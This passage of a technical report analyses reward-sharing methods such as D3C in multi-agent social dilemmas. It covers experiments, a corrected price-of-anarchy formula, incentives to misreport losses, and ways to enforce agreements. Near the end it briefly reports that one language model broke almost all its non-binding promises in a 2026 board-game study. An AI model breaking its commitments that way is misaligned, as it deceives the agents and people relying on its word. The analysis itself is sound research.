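Random drift may explain some of the sharing in D3C's larger experiments, but the results can still show whether agents that share do better than agents that don't. This requires a selfish baseline, in which the same agents learn only from their own rewards. The baseline also shows whether the game was a dilemma for those agents. Gemp and colleagues found that a small variant of Cleanup, with fast-growing apples and agents that face in only one direction, was not. LIO's developers had used the same variant, and selfish learners had failed at it in their experiments, but in Gemp and colleagues' runs selfish learners reached the highest possible total reward. D3C came close to that total, and so did LIO, judging by its published curves. Gemp and colleagues did not run LIO themselves because it needs access to every agent's policy. Since selfish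 agents can solve this game, it can't show which way of sharing works better.

A fully cooperative baseline, in which every agent learns from the group's average reward, shows how much room there is for improvement. Other agents can beat this baseline, because a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped, although Gemp and colleagues call it the best possible baseline. In Clean Up, one of nine simulated dilemmas in the *SocialJax* suite, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report an average return of 970 with a fully shared reward and 1,780 when each agent weighted every other agent's reward half as heavily as its own.

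A fair test reports individual returns as well as the group's total, because the total can rise while one member loses. It repeats the training, because results depend on random starting points, and it pairs the trained agents with unfamiliar partners, because agents that learn together may rely on one another's habits. Mixing also changes the size of the rewards an agent learns from, and that change alone can affect learning. Mohamed and colleagues check for this by including agents whose own rewards are rescaled but who receive no information about the others.

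The table lists Gemp and colleagues' main tests. A dash means that they do not give the number.

| Test | Agents | Runs | Result with D3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Braess network | 4 | 1,000 | Close to the best average time |
| Random Braess networks | 4 | 1,000 networks | Shorter trips on average than selfish drivers |
| Quadratic dilemma | 10 | 1,000 | Reached the lowest total loss |
| Trust-Your-Brother | 2 | 1,000 | Approached the highest total |
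| Coins | 2 | 10 | Approached the cooperative baseline |
| Cleanup | 5 | 10 | Higher total and individual returns than selfish agents |
| HarvestPatch | – | – | Higher total than selfish agents, but slow gains |

Agents had exact gradients in the first three tests and learned from rewards in the others. None of the tests used unfamiliar partners.

### Random roads

The random networks show that D3C's success did not depend on one set of travel times. Each has the layout of the original Braess network but its own travel times, chosen to produce Braess's paradox.

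The ranges for these times limit how much time selfish driving can waste. In the worst case, the two congested roads take 20 minutes per car, the two uncongested roads take 90 minutes, and the shortcut takes 10. Four selfish drivers then need 170 minutes each, while an even split between the outer routes takes 130. The price of anarchy in these networks is therefore at most about 1.31.

### The price of anarchy in the quadratic dilemma

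In the n-player dilemma, each player chooses a number for each of the others, where zero means complete defection. A player wants the n − 1 numbers the others choose for it to equal c and all the rest, including those it chooses, to be zero. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between the actual numbers and the ones it wants.

Selfish players set everything to zero. Each player then gets a result that differs from what it wants by c in n − 1 places, so it has a loss of (n − 1)c², and the total loss is n(n − 1)c².

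To find the lowest total, take any one of the numbers, x. One player wants it to be c and the other n − 1 players want it to be zero, so it contributes

(n − 1)x² + (x − c)²

to the total. This is lowest at x = c/n, where it equals (n − 1)c²/n. There are n(n − 1) such numbers, so the lowest total is (n − 1)²c², and the price of anarchy is

n(n − 1)c² / ((n − 1)²c²) = n/(n − 1)

The price of anarchy is n/(n − 1), because c cancels out. It is 2 for two players and 10/9 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. Gemp and colleagues instead give n/(c(n − 1)), because they write the equilibrium loss as n(n − 1)c, without squaring c. They therefore conclude that the price of anarchy grows without limit as c approaches zero. The two formulas agree only when c = 1.

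The error doesn't affect their main experiment, which used c = 1, but it changes what another experiment shows. They say that a ten-player game with c = 1/9 has a price of anarchy of 10, and report that D3C reduced it to 1. The true starting value is 10/9, as in the main experiment. With c = 1/9, every loss is 81 times smaller, so the test shows that D3C can handle a change of scale, but not that it can resolve a more severe dilemma.

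Selfish behaviour can still be arbitrarily wasteful in other games. In the previous section's example with the small constant κ, the price of anarchy is 1/(κ(2 − κ)), which grows without limit as κ approaches zero. Gemp and colleagues report no D3C experiment on that game. The largest price of anarchy in their tests with exact gradients was 2, in the two-player quadratic dilemma, where D3C also reached the optimum.

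Agents in the road and quadratic tests started from random strategies, so the tests don't show whether D3C can move a group out of a bad equilibrium it has already settled into. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level* tested fixed sharing under harder conditions, starting with agents that had already learned to be selfish.

### Two-agent games with learned behaviour

In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two prey around a table, modeled as a ring of six squares. The nearer prey can escape only if the other moves out of its way at the same time. A prey receives a loss of 0.01 for trying to move and a loss of 1 for ending up next to the predator. A selfish prey that is in no danger therefore has no immediate reason to move.

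D3C agents learned to make way for each other, but this dilemma takes very little sharing to resolve. Over a single step, a prey that moves aside loses 0.01 and can save the other 1. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma calculation, moving aside lowers the prey's mixed loss if its weight on its own loss is below 1/1.01, or about 0.99, which is where D3C agents start. According to Gemp and colleagues, the agents went on to attend to each other's rewards instead of their own, which is far more sharing than this calculation requires.

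In Coins, a harder test, two agents move around a grid of 25 squares for 500 steps. Each earns 1 for every coin it takes, including the other agent's coins. The total reward of D3C agents came close to that of agents trained on the sum of both rewards.

However, the agents did not cooperate steadily. In one run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, later began taking them again, and then returned to cooperating. The weight each agent gave its own loss rose sharply during the lapse. Similar oscillations occurred under various settings, so an average over all of training can hide periods in which the agents harmed each other.

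The two agents' weights also tended to move together. Gemp and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 to 0.34 between changes in one agent's weights and changes in the other's. They compared these with correlations between randomly paired weight histories and found that such close matches were unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.018).

They describe this pattern as reciprocity, but the agents may simply have been reacting to the same events. If both begin taking the wrong coins, both returns fall, and both agents have a reason to change their weights. The result is still useful because it suggests that returns probably had some influence on the weights. Each agent draws its trial directions independently, so random drift alone would not have made their weights move together more closely than weights from different runs.

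### Cleanup and HarvestPatch

In Cleanup, Gemp and colleagues compared five D3C agents with selfish and fully cooperative agents. They chose D3C's settings using five separate runs before the ten they report, which is good practice. But they used default settings for the underlying learning algorithm, so a better-tuned selfish baseline might have narrowed the gap with D3C.

D3C raised both the group's total return and the agents' individual returns above those of selfish agents. It also beat the selfish baseline in HarvestPatch, but improved slowly.

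When a method improves slowly, how it compares with others depends on when training stops. In a similar harvesting game in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, two older methods peaked quickly and then declined, while the new method slowly reached about the same peak and finished above them. A short experiment would have favoured the older methods.

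### Who bears the cost

In Cleanup, the fully cooperative agents always ended up with three eating apples while two cleaned the river and earned nothing from the game. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something. Gemp and colleagues illustrate this with three runs picked at random from the ten.

How unfair the fixed division is depends on whether the agents actually transfer their rewards. If they do, two full-time cleaners under an even split each receive a fifth of everything the others eat, and nobody is worse off for cleaning. If mixing only changes what the agents learn from, the cleaners get nothing, so this is the case where turn-taking matters most.

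Gemp and colleagues also constructed a two-player game in which the lowest total loss is extremely unfair:

f₁ = x₁²

f₂ = x₂² − 1.1x₁²

Selfish players both choose 0 and lose nothing. When player 1 moves from 0 to x₁, its own loss rises by x₁² and player 2's falls by 1.1x₁², so the total falls by 0.1x₁². A group that cares only about the total would push x₁ towards infinity, and player 1's loss would grow without limit.

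D3C stopped with losses of 1.079 for player 1 and −1.162 for player 2. Gemp and colleagues take this as a sign that D3C implicitly avoids inequality. It avoided the extreme outcome, but player 1 still gave up 1.079, about 13 times the group's gain of 0.083.

Player 1 stopped because of the ratio between its weights. Its mixed loss depends on x₁ through the term (A₁₁ − 1.1A₂₁)x₁², which is zero when A₁₁ is 1.1 times A₂₁. (Gemp and colleagues print A₁₂ here, but player 1's objective uses A₂₁.) At that ratio, player 1 has no reason to change x₁, whatever the value of x₁. D3C therefore doesn't optimize for a particular degree of fairness, and a different starting point or learning speed could have left player 1 with a much larger or smaller loss.

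Without transfers, player 1 would have done better to stay selfish. Real transfers would almost eliminate the unfairness. At the same ratio, player 1's mixed loss is A₂₁x₂². The reported losses imply that x₂² is about 0.025, so player 1 would lose at most 0.025, and player 2 would keep all of the group's gain.

In the election described earlier, candidates of the same party came to share their losses within 1,000 training steps, although nobody had assigned them to teams.

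Gemp and colleagues checked whether the parties were still competing by examining how the candidates' strategies would move under gradient descent. Competition makes strategies circle, as in the zero-sum game with losses x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂. The strategies circled at a speed of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for two perfect teams and 0 for four candidates who all minimise the total loss. The learned weights therefore kept about 84% of the competition between perfect teams. This single, simple simulation shows that teams can form, but not how reliably they do.

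### Aiming for equality or lower emissions

Kwon and colleagues replaced the total loss in D3C with other goals, while the agents still learned from mixtures of their own losses. In the Braess network, they did ten training runs for each of four goals: low total travel time, equal travel times, both together, and low emissions.

For the emissions goal, they imagined one tree on each outer route and two on the shortcut, with each tree offsetting one car. If all four cars take the shortcut, or split evenly between the outer routes, two cars' emissions are not offset. Emissions fall to zero when two drivers take the shortcut and one takes each outer route. This is the middle arrangement in the earlier table for this network, so offsetting all emissions adds only 2.5 minutes to the average trip.

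D3C did best on equality, emissions and the combined goal when it aimed for each one directly, but travel time fell further when the goal also included equality. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the equality term helps the learning process find the best solution. The middle arrangement may explain this, since it is only slightly slower than the optimum and so gives drivers who aim for a low total travel time little incentive to leave. Its travel times are also unequal, so an equality goal gives them another reason to leave.

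Equality alone is a poor goal because four drivers who all take the shortcut have equal trips of 80 minutes, and a group that cares only about equality has no reason to change. In these runs, D3C achieved equality but increased travel time.

Kwon and colleagues also tested the penalty that Gemp and colleagues included to keep agents close to their original, selfish weights. The penalty is supposed to make joining more attractive to individuals, but in the two-player quadratic dilemma, a larger penalty raised the players' own losses and made D3C worse at reaching the chosen goal. Without the penalty, D3C found outcomes where neither player could improve without the other getting worse.

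### A larger Cleanup group and unfamiliar partners

Kwon and colleagues then trained groups of seven agents in Clean Up, with three runs for each goal. When D3C optimized for a high total reward, the agents harvested apples inefficiently. When it optimized for both a high total and equal rewards, they gathered about as much as fully cooperative agents and shared it far more equally. In the cooperative groups, two or three agents did all the cleaning.

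This test is the closest to a replication of D3C's original Cleanup result, and the original goal failed. It was not independent, because two of the original researchers took part. It also used seven agents instead of five and a different learning algorithm. With only three runs, the failure might be partly due to chance. Still, it suggests that D3C's success in the smaller group may not carry over to larger ones without a change of goal.

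The experiment also shows why an equality score means little without the agents' total earnings. Selfish agents scored among the highest on equality because they all earned little. In the harvesting game in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference*, every method scored high on equality, so the measure could not distinguish them.

Kwon and colleagues then placed their trained agents with bots the agents had not encountered before. They list seven scenarios, in which the bots clean for others, free-ride, take turns or reciprocate. The agents received no further training, so any benefit had to come from behavior they had already learned.

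Agents trained for a high total and equal rewards had the best average score. They beat agents trained in the test scenarios, whose score Kwon and colleagues had intended as an upper limit, so the agents trained in those scenarios had evidently not learned the best possible behaviour. Kwon and colleagues suspect that turn-taking made the higher-scoring agents more adaptable, but they did not test this.

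The scores measure only the trained agents' own rewards. An agent that visits a group of altruistic cleaners can score well by eating apples and never cleaning, so a high score in that scenario is not evidence of cooperation. The scenario with free-riding bots is more informative because the trained agents have to keep the river clean themselves.

### Comparisons since 2024

Searches of preprints from 2024 to October 2026 found no independent replication of D3C, no direct comparison with a rival method, and no test with more than ten agents. Recent experiments with other methods show what future tests of D3C should examine.

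Group size can affect both training time and results. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents propose joint commitments in a game where each can contribute to a public good. Groups of two to ten reached agreement more than 99% of the time, but training took 32 hours with ten agents, compared with 4 hours with two. If each agent can contribute up to 1 and the group divides 1.5 times the contributions equally, the best total is half the number of agents. Groups of two and three came very close to this, but groups of ten reached 3.66 out of 5, so a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that a large group gets close to the best total.

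Learned sharing can also depend on the scale of the rewards. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that LIO agents cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma but stopped when the researchers rescaled its payoffs, although the temptation to defect was the same relative to the other payoffs. Their method, DRIVE, bases transfers on differences between agents' rewards. If a lone defector earns 0 and its partner earns −3, the defector gives its partner the difference of 3, which leaves the defector with −3. It would have earned −1 by cooperating. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number also multiplies the transfer by that number, so cooperation remains the better choice.

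D3C may be sensitive to the scale of rewards when it learns from them, because its constant ε does not change with that scale. In the worked example from the previous section, the change in return accounted for about 1% of the update to the weights when ε was 100. If all rewards were 100 times larger, the change would account for half. Running D3C with rescaled rewards would show whether this affects cooperation.

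The most useful missing comparison is with fixed shares between the two extremes. *SocialJax* reports such results for several games, but not for D3C. The columns of this table give the weight an agent puts on each of the other agents' rewards, relative to its own.

| Game | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (even split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
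| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The Coins results fit a simple calculation. When an agent takes the wrong coin, it gains 1 and the other agent loses 2, if the penalty is the same as in Gemp and colleagues' version. The other agent's loss is 3 if it would otherwise have collected the coin. Sharing should therefore deter agents from taking the wrong coin once the own weight falls below a threshold between 2/3 and 3/4. A relative weight of 0.25 corresponds to an own weight of 4/5, which is too high, and a relative weight of 0.5 corresponds to 2/3. The return rises from 93 to 162 between these two relative weights and barely changes at higher ones.

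In Clean Up, the best relative weight in *SocialJax* is 0.5. For seven agents, this means an own weight of 0.25, which agrees with the earlier estimate of 0.25 to 0.29 in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. The results agree less well on harvesting. An own weight of 0.29, or a relative weight of 0.4, was enough for seven agents in the earlier study, while the agents in *SocialJax* needed an even split to reach their best return. The two studies used different maps and training methods, and agents in the earlier one had first learned the game in smaller groups.

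No single fixed weight does well in every game. An even split gives the best return in Gift Refinement, where agents must trust others to return their gifts, but only 54% of the best return in Clean Up. This is a good reason to let agents learn how much to share. But Gemp and colleagues did not compare D3C with any fixed share between selfishness and an even split, so we don't know whether D3C does as well as the best of these.

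## Getting agents to join, report honestly and keep their commitments

In their main experiments, Gemp and colleagues programmed every agent to share. Independent agents could refuse to join, misstate their losses or keep what they had promised to hand over. As evidence that selfish agents would want to join, Gemp and colleagues show that individual agents do better in groups that use D3C than in groups that don't. But an agent deciding whether to join has to compare joining with staying out while the others share.

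### Announcing a share before the game

Suppose two agents are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Before playing, each agent announces what share of its reward it will give the other, g₁ for the first agent and g₂ for the second. Neither agent can change its share after announcing it.

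Agent 1 keeps a fraction 1 − g₁ of its own reward and receives a fraction g₂ of agent 2's. If an agent cooperates when it is indifferent, agent 1 cooperates when

3g₂ ≥ 1 − g₁

and agent 2 cooperates when 3g₁ ≥ 1 − g₂.

If neither agent gives anything, both defect and earn 1, but this is not an equilibrium. Agent 1 can do better by giving agent 2 just over 1/3 of its reward. Agent 2 then cooperates, because it gets back slightly more than the 1 it gives up. Agent 1 has no share in agent 2's reward, so it defects, earns 4 and keeps nearly 8/3. Agent 2 ends with just over 4/3. Both gain, agent 1 more than agent 2, but their total of 4 is still well below the 6 they could reach.

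Agent 2 now has a reason to give as well. If the other agent gives a share g, an agent does best by giving (1 − g)/3, the smallest share that makes the other cooperate. The best reply to 1/3 is 2/9, the best reply to that is 7/27, and further replies approach 1/4. When both give 1/4, both cooperate and earn 3. An agent that gave more would get nothing extra in return, and if it gave less, both would defect and it would earn at most 1.25. Giving 1/4 each is therefore an equilibrium, and the only one in which agents do not randomise. Each agent is left with an own weight of 3/4, which is the self-interest level of this game.

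The assumption that indifferent agents cooperate matters little. If they defect instead, each agent has to give slightly more than the limit. For example, if shares must be whole percentages, there is an equilibrium in which one agent gives 25% and the other 26%.

Joining is less attractive to an agent that expects the other to cooperate anyway. In Chicken, a lone defector earns 4, while mutual cooperation earns each agent 3. An agent confident that the other will cooperate therefore expects to lose 1 by signing an agreement that makes both cooperate. Willis and colleagues conclude that in partial social dilemmas, every sharing agreement is irrational to join under some beliefs an agent might hold.

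### When agents can promise anything

Agents that can bind themselves to share can presumably make other binding promises. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, let each agent promise payments that depend on any combination of actions. All agents know the payoffs, promises cost nothing to make, and everyone has to keep them. Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will deal with externalities themselves, so many economists would expect such agents to reach the best outcome.

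In Jackson and Wilkie's main example, two agents can each contribute one unit to a public good. Contributing costs 5. Each agent gets 4 from the first unit and 3 more from the second, whoever provides them.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each agent promises to transfer 2 to the other for contributing, neither can gain by not contributing, and they reach the best total of 4. Earlier work on matching contributions had proposed this solution. Jackson and Wilkie asked whether each agent would want to make that promise.

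Suppose B offers A 2 for contributing, but A promises B 1.10 for every unit that either of them contributes. A would then have to pay B 1.10 for its own contribution, which leaves too little of B's 2 to make contributing worthwhile. B still contributes, because the 1.10 it receives slightly exceeds the 1 it loses by contributing alone. A's promise has therefore committed A to free-riding, and A ends with 2.90 and B with 0.10, for a total of 3.

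Jackson and Wilkie define an agent's "solo payoff" as the most it could secure if it were the only one making promises. They prove that in a two-agent game, agents can settle on definite promises and actions only if each gets at least its solo payoff. In this game, the solo payoff is 3, because an agent can contribute nothing and pay the other just over 1 to contribute. The two agents would need a total of 6, but they can earn at most 4. The only equilibria are therefore inefficient, and in them the agents choose their promises at random.

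The Prisoner's Dilemma in this report is a more favourable case. An agent that pays the other 1 to cooperate, and defects itself, earns 4 − 1 = 3, no more than it earns from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation also meets Jackson and Wilkie's full condition, which accounts for the payments that sustain an outcome. The agents can sustain it by each promising to pay the other 1 if it alone defects. The games differ because the public good has diminishing returns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first and second acts of cooperation each add 2 to the total. In the public-good game, the first contribution adds 3 and the second only 1, so an agent that pays the other to make the first contribution has little reason to make the second itself.

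Restricting agents to simple shares can help in the public-good game. If each gives away 40% of its payoff, both are barely willing to contribute. An agent that offers less could end up as the only contributor, with a payoff of at most 1. If agents expect this, 40% each is an equilibrium. But if one agent offers 15%, it is also stable for the other to contribute alone, which earns the first agent 3. Sharing therefore works here only if the agents expect whichever offers less to end up worse off.

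Promises can even upset an outcome that is already stable and efficient. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, each agent has three actions. Both earn 2 if both choose the first action. If both choose the second, A earns 3 and B earns 0, and if both choose the third, B earns 3 and A earns 0. Both earn 0 otherwise. Without promises, both choosing the first action is an equilibrium and gives the highest total payoff. But A can promise B a large payment for choosing the second action when A chooses something else, and a tiny payment when both choose it. The second action is then always best for B. A then chooses it too, pays only the tiny amount, and earns almost 3. B can do the same with the third action, so the efficient outcome is no longer an equilibrium once promises are allowed.

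The published version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), kept the conclusion that binding side payments do not always lead to efficiency. Later work changed the way agents reach agreement. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two agents who take turns making offers preserve more of a particular kind of efficiency than two who make them simultaneously. In *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2016), agents negotiate contracts, and every consistent equilibrium with two agents is efficient. The inefficiency in Jackson and Wilkie's examples therefore comes from letting each agent bind itself to any promise without the other's consent, not from binding commitments alone.

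### Staying outside the agreement

Ellingsen and Paltseva find a different problem when there are more than two agents. If agents can choose whether to take part in the negotiations, some may stay away and benefit from the agreement the others reach.

For example, in a three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 1 and brings each of the other two 1.50. If everyone cooperates, each earns 3, and if everyone defects, each earns 1. Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree to split their rewards equally. When one of them cooperates, the pair loses 1 and gains 1.50, so both cooperate. Agent 3 stays out of the agreement and defects. It receives 1.50 from each of them and keeps the 1 it would have spent on cooperating, for a total of 4, while agents 1 and 2 earn 1.50 each.

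Agent 3 would get only 3 by joining, so it stays out. The other two keep their agreement because they would get only 1 each without it. The group's total is therefore 7 instead of 9. The problem is worse in large groups. If each agent's cooperation is worth 3 in total and the benefit spreads evenly, an agreement works once slightly more than a third of the agents have signed it, and the rest do better outside.

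One solution is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, like those in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments. Agent 3 then has to choose between 3 and 1. But if it refuses, agents 1 and 2 can still gain 0.50 each by signing a new contract without it. Unless they can rule this out in advance, agent 3 has little reason to take the condition seriously. Ellingsen and Paltseva suggest that collective ownership can prevent free-riding when actions involve using assets. For example, if villagers owned their forest jointly, a villager who rejected the logging agreement would have no right to log.

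Gemp and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about agents that stay out. They prove that agents using D3C do better than selfish ones in their quadratic dilemma, where each agent chooses a separate number for each of the others, and zero means defection. Suppose that m of the n agents set all their numbers to zero. With the settings of the main experiment, the proof has three steps:

1. Each defector adds 1 to every cooperator's loss, which makes m in all.
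2. The n − m cooperators face a smaller version of the same dilemma among themselves. If they minimise their total loss, this adds (n − m − 1)²/(n − m) to each one's loss.
3. A defector loses at least n − 1, the loss when everyone defects. Subtracting the cooperator's loss from this leaves (n − m − 1)/(n − m).

Cooperators are therefore ahead by at least that amount, which is positive if there are two or more of them. A lone cooperator gains nothing. The proof also assumes that D3C finds the cooperators' best outcome.

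The third step is correct, but Gemp and colleagues don't justify it fully. They point out that mutual defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, which only means that an agent would lose by changing its own choice, whereas here other agents have changed theirs. A defector still loses n − 1 because nobody cooperates with it, and it loses a further (n − m − 1)/(n − m) because it wants the others to defect against one another. The true gap is therefore twice what the proof guarantees. In the earlier example with ten agents and three defectors, each defector loses 9.86 and each cooperator loses 8.14.

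Cooperators earn more than defectors because they can cooperate with one another and withhold cooperation from defectors. If everyone receives the benefits of cooperation, defectors earn more. Suppose that each agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the payoffs of the other n − 1 agents by 3 in total, split evenly. A defector benefits from every cooperator, while a cooperator benefits only from the other cooperators and loses 1 by cooperating. Each defector therefore earns 1 + 3/(n − 1) more than each cooperator, however many agents cooperate. With ten agents, three of them defectors, each cooperator has a net gain of 1 and each defector a net gain of 2.33.

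The proof may therefore apply to trading partners, who can choose whom to deal with, but it does not apply to agents that clean a shared river.

### False reports

An agent that joins may still misreport its losses. In the project worth +50, −20 and −20 to three agents, equal sharing gives each of them 3.33 if all report honestly. If agent 2 claims to lose 29, the reported total is 1, so the group still builds. Each agent should then end with a third of that total, 0.33, so agent 2 receives 29.33 to cover its claimed loss and its share. Its real loss is 20, so it ends with 9.33, while the other two end with 0.33 each.

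This lie only redistributes the gain, but lies can also stop good projects when agents are unsure of one another's values. Suppose that agent 1's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60, and that agents 1 and 3 report honestly. If agent 2 overstates its loss by x, the group builds only when agent 1's value v₁ is at least 40 + x, and agent 2 then gets

(v₁ − 40)/3 + 2x/3

A larger x raises this amount but makes building less likely. Agent 2 does best with x = 8, which increases its expected gain from 3.33 to 6. The group now turns down 40% of the projects it should build, and its expected total falls from 10 to 8.40.

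If an agent puts weight s on its own loss and overstates that loss by x, it passes an extra (1 − s)x to the others. In a large group that shares equally, this is almost the whole exaggeration. Sharing more therefore strengthens agents' incentive to lie about their losses as well as their incentive to cooperate.

Agents can also gain by lying when they don't transfer losses to each other. D3C doesn't check that the rewards agents broadcast are accurate. In the two-agent game with losses f₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² and f₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)², both agents contribute 1/2 under an even split. If agent 1 broadcasts twice its actual loss, agent 2 gives that loss twice the weight it should and contributes 2/3. The table shows the actual losses, with agent 1's first.

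| | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 doubles its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is honest | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.36 |
| Agent 1 doubles its loss | 0.36, 0.69 | 0.56, 0.56 |

Each agent does better by doubling, whatever the other does, but both lose more when both double than when neither does, so reporting is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both exaggerated without limit, each would contribute almost 1 and lose almost 1, as much as if they had never shared.

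VCG payments would make honest reporting each agent's best choice, but they would usually leave a surplus. The alternative is to measure losses directly, but some are hard to measure.

### Hidden effort

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which only total output can be measured and each member's effort is hidden. Suppose that each of n agents chooses an effort e, which adds e to the output and costs the agent e²/2. The group does best when everyone chooses 1. Output is then n and the total cost is n/2, leaving the group n/2.

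If the agents share output equally, one more unit of effort brings an agent only 1/n, so each agent chooses e = 1/n. Total output is then 1 for any n, the total cost is 1/(2n), and the group's net payoff is 1 − 1/(2n).

| Agents | Group total with equal shares of output | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 50 |

Holmstrom's theorem shows that dividing the output differently cannot fix this. Under its assumptions, no rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces can make the best effort levels a Nash equilibrium. Border's (2004) lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, set out these assumptions. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, with constant or diminishing returns. Each agent's cost also rises smoothly, at a constant or increasing rate. Agents care only about their pay minus this cost. The best outcome requires some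 effort from everyone and leaves a positive surplus.

The proof for smooth rules starts from the best outcome, where each agent's last unit of effort adds exactly as much to output as it costs the agent. The agent will make that effort only if its pay rises by the full amount the effort adds. With n agents, each extra unit of output would therefore have to raise total pay by n units, but there is only one unit to pay out.

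Border points out that this argument doesn't cover rules under which pay jumps at some level of output. The complete proof uses the fact that nobody can tell who has slacked. Suppose ten agents all choose an effort of 1, and one considers reducing its effort to 0.90. It would save 0.50 − 0.405 = 0.095, so its pay must fall by at least that much to deter it. Since any of the ten could be responsible for the missing output, everyone's pay must fall by at least 0.095, or at least 0.95 in total. But output falls by only 0.10, so a rule that pays out all the output can cut total pay by only 0.10.

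More complicated rules don't help, even if the team settles for less than the best outcome. Iwata's *Team production and constant share* shows that no budget-balanced rule earns a team more than the best fixed percentage split of its output. In our example, the best fixed split is equal, so ten agents can get at most 0.95 out of a possible 5.

Withholding money when output falls short removes the limit. In Border's example, each agent gets a fixed payment if output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise. With ten agents and a best level of 10, each could get 0.90, which leaves 0.40 after the cost of its effort, while an agent that slacks gets nothing. Nobody working is also an equilibrium, because no agent would produce 10 units alone.

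Someone also has to take the money that the agents don't receive. Holmstrom sees this as a role for a principal, such as an owner who does not work in the team, and suggests that it gives firms whose owners are partly separate from the team an advantage over partnerships. But the owner gains when the team falls short. If output is 10, the owner keeps 1, and if it is 9.90, the owner keeps all 9.90. The owner could therefore profit by bribing one agent to produce slightly less.

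Loss mixing can avoid Holmstrom's result without withholding money if the agents share costs as well as output, as in the earlier example of an hour's work. Each agent then chooses an effort of 1. The result does not apply because payments now depend on each agent's costs, which someone must be able to observe.

Partial observation already helps a great deal. If the group can observe and share a fraction q of each agent's cost, an agent chooses an effort of

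e = 1/(n(1 − q) + q)

With ten agents, the group gets 1.65 of the possible 5 when q = 0.5 and 3.88 when q = 0.9. Recording most of the cost, such as hours worked and materials used, may therefore be enough to make sharing worthwhile, as long as agents can't falsify the records.

### Enforcing the agreement

Even if the agents have joined and their rewards are known, each would rather keep the share of its reward that it promised to others. Willis and colleagues leave open how to enforce the transfers but mention reputation, legal contracts, smart contracts and programs that can inspect one another.

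Reputation can enforce promises without a central party, because agents can stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. But a promise to share that relies on reputation alone adds nothing to a promise to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can defect and also refuse to hand over any of its reward. It then earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, while an agent that keeps its word earns 3 each time. Keeping the promise does at least as well as breaking it if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3, and the same condition applies when the agents promise only to cooperate. Sharing therefore needs stronger enforcement to work where reputation alone would fail. If agents often change partners, somebody also has to keep a record of who cheated.

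A legal contract relies on a court, which has to establish what each party earned and usually acts only after a dispute. Willis and colleagues recommend legal contracts for people and companies, so an AI agent's operator would normally be the party to the contract. Jackson and Wilkie note that a court may treat a promise to pay as invalid if the payment depends only on the promiser's own action, because the other party gives nothing in return. In the public-good example, A used such a promise to commit itself to free-riding, so refusing to enforce it could protect cooperation. However, Jackson and Wilkie add that agents could get around the rule by making the payment depend slightly on the other's action. Courts may also have good reason to reject a sharing agreement that harms outsiders, such as one between firms that want to keep prices high.

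A smart contract is computer code, usually on a blockchain, that makes a payment automatically when certain conditions hold. No court has to order the payment, but the code can only pay out money it controls, so agents must route their rewards through the contract or leave a deposit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that gives away a quarter of its reward owes at most 1, so a deposit of 1 is enough. In a group of 100 where each agent gives away 97% of its reward, the deposit would have to cover nearly all of the largest possible reward. The code also needs data on what each agent earned. If that data comes from outside the blockchain, whoever supplies it can control who pays by misreporting the earnings.

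With inspectable programs, each agent submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent A could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Agent B earns 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting any other, so it has a reason to copy A's. The agents don't need transfers or a court. But requiring identical text is fragile, because a single extra space would lead to defection.

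Programs can instead simulate each other, but if each always simulates the other before acting, the simulation never ends. One solution is for a program to cooperate unconditionally 5% of the time and otherwise copy what the other does in the simulation. The chain of simulations then eventually ends, and two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects would average 1.15 against this one, while a program that cooperates would earn 3. Someone trustworthy still has to run the programs and guarantee that the published versions are the ones that act. The method is also harder to apply to language models, because reading a model's parameters does not reveal what it will do.

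Experiments with language models in 2026 show why enforcement matters. In Wyse and colleagues' board game, one model kept almost all its non-binding promises and another broke almost all of its own, so an agent that doesn't know which model it is dealing with cannot safely rely on such promises. A separate model interpreted contracts written in ordinary language, as a court would. In these experiments and in Tewolde and colleagues', the researchers provided a trusted system that made the agreed payments, but independent agents would have to find or build one.

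| Method | What someone has to check | Central party | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Past behaviour | None, or a record-keeper | Agents must expect to meet again |
| Legal contract | Rewards, if there is a dispute | A court | Somebody has to bring and prove a case |
| Smart contract | Rewards, every time | Whoever supplies outside data | It can pay only from money it holds |
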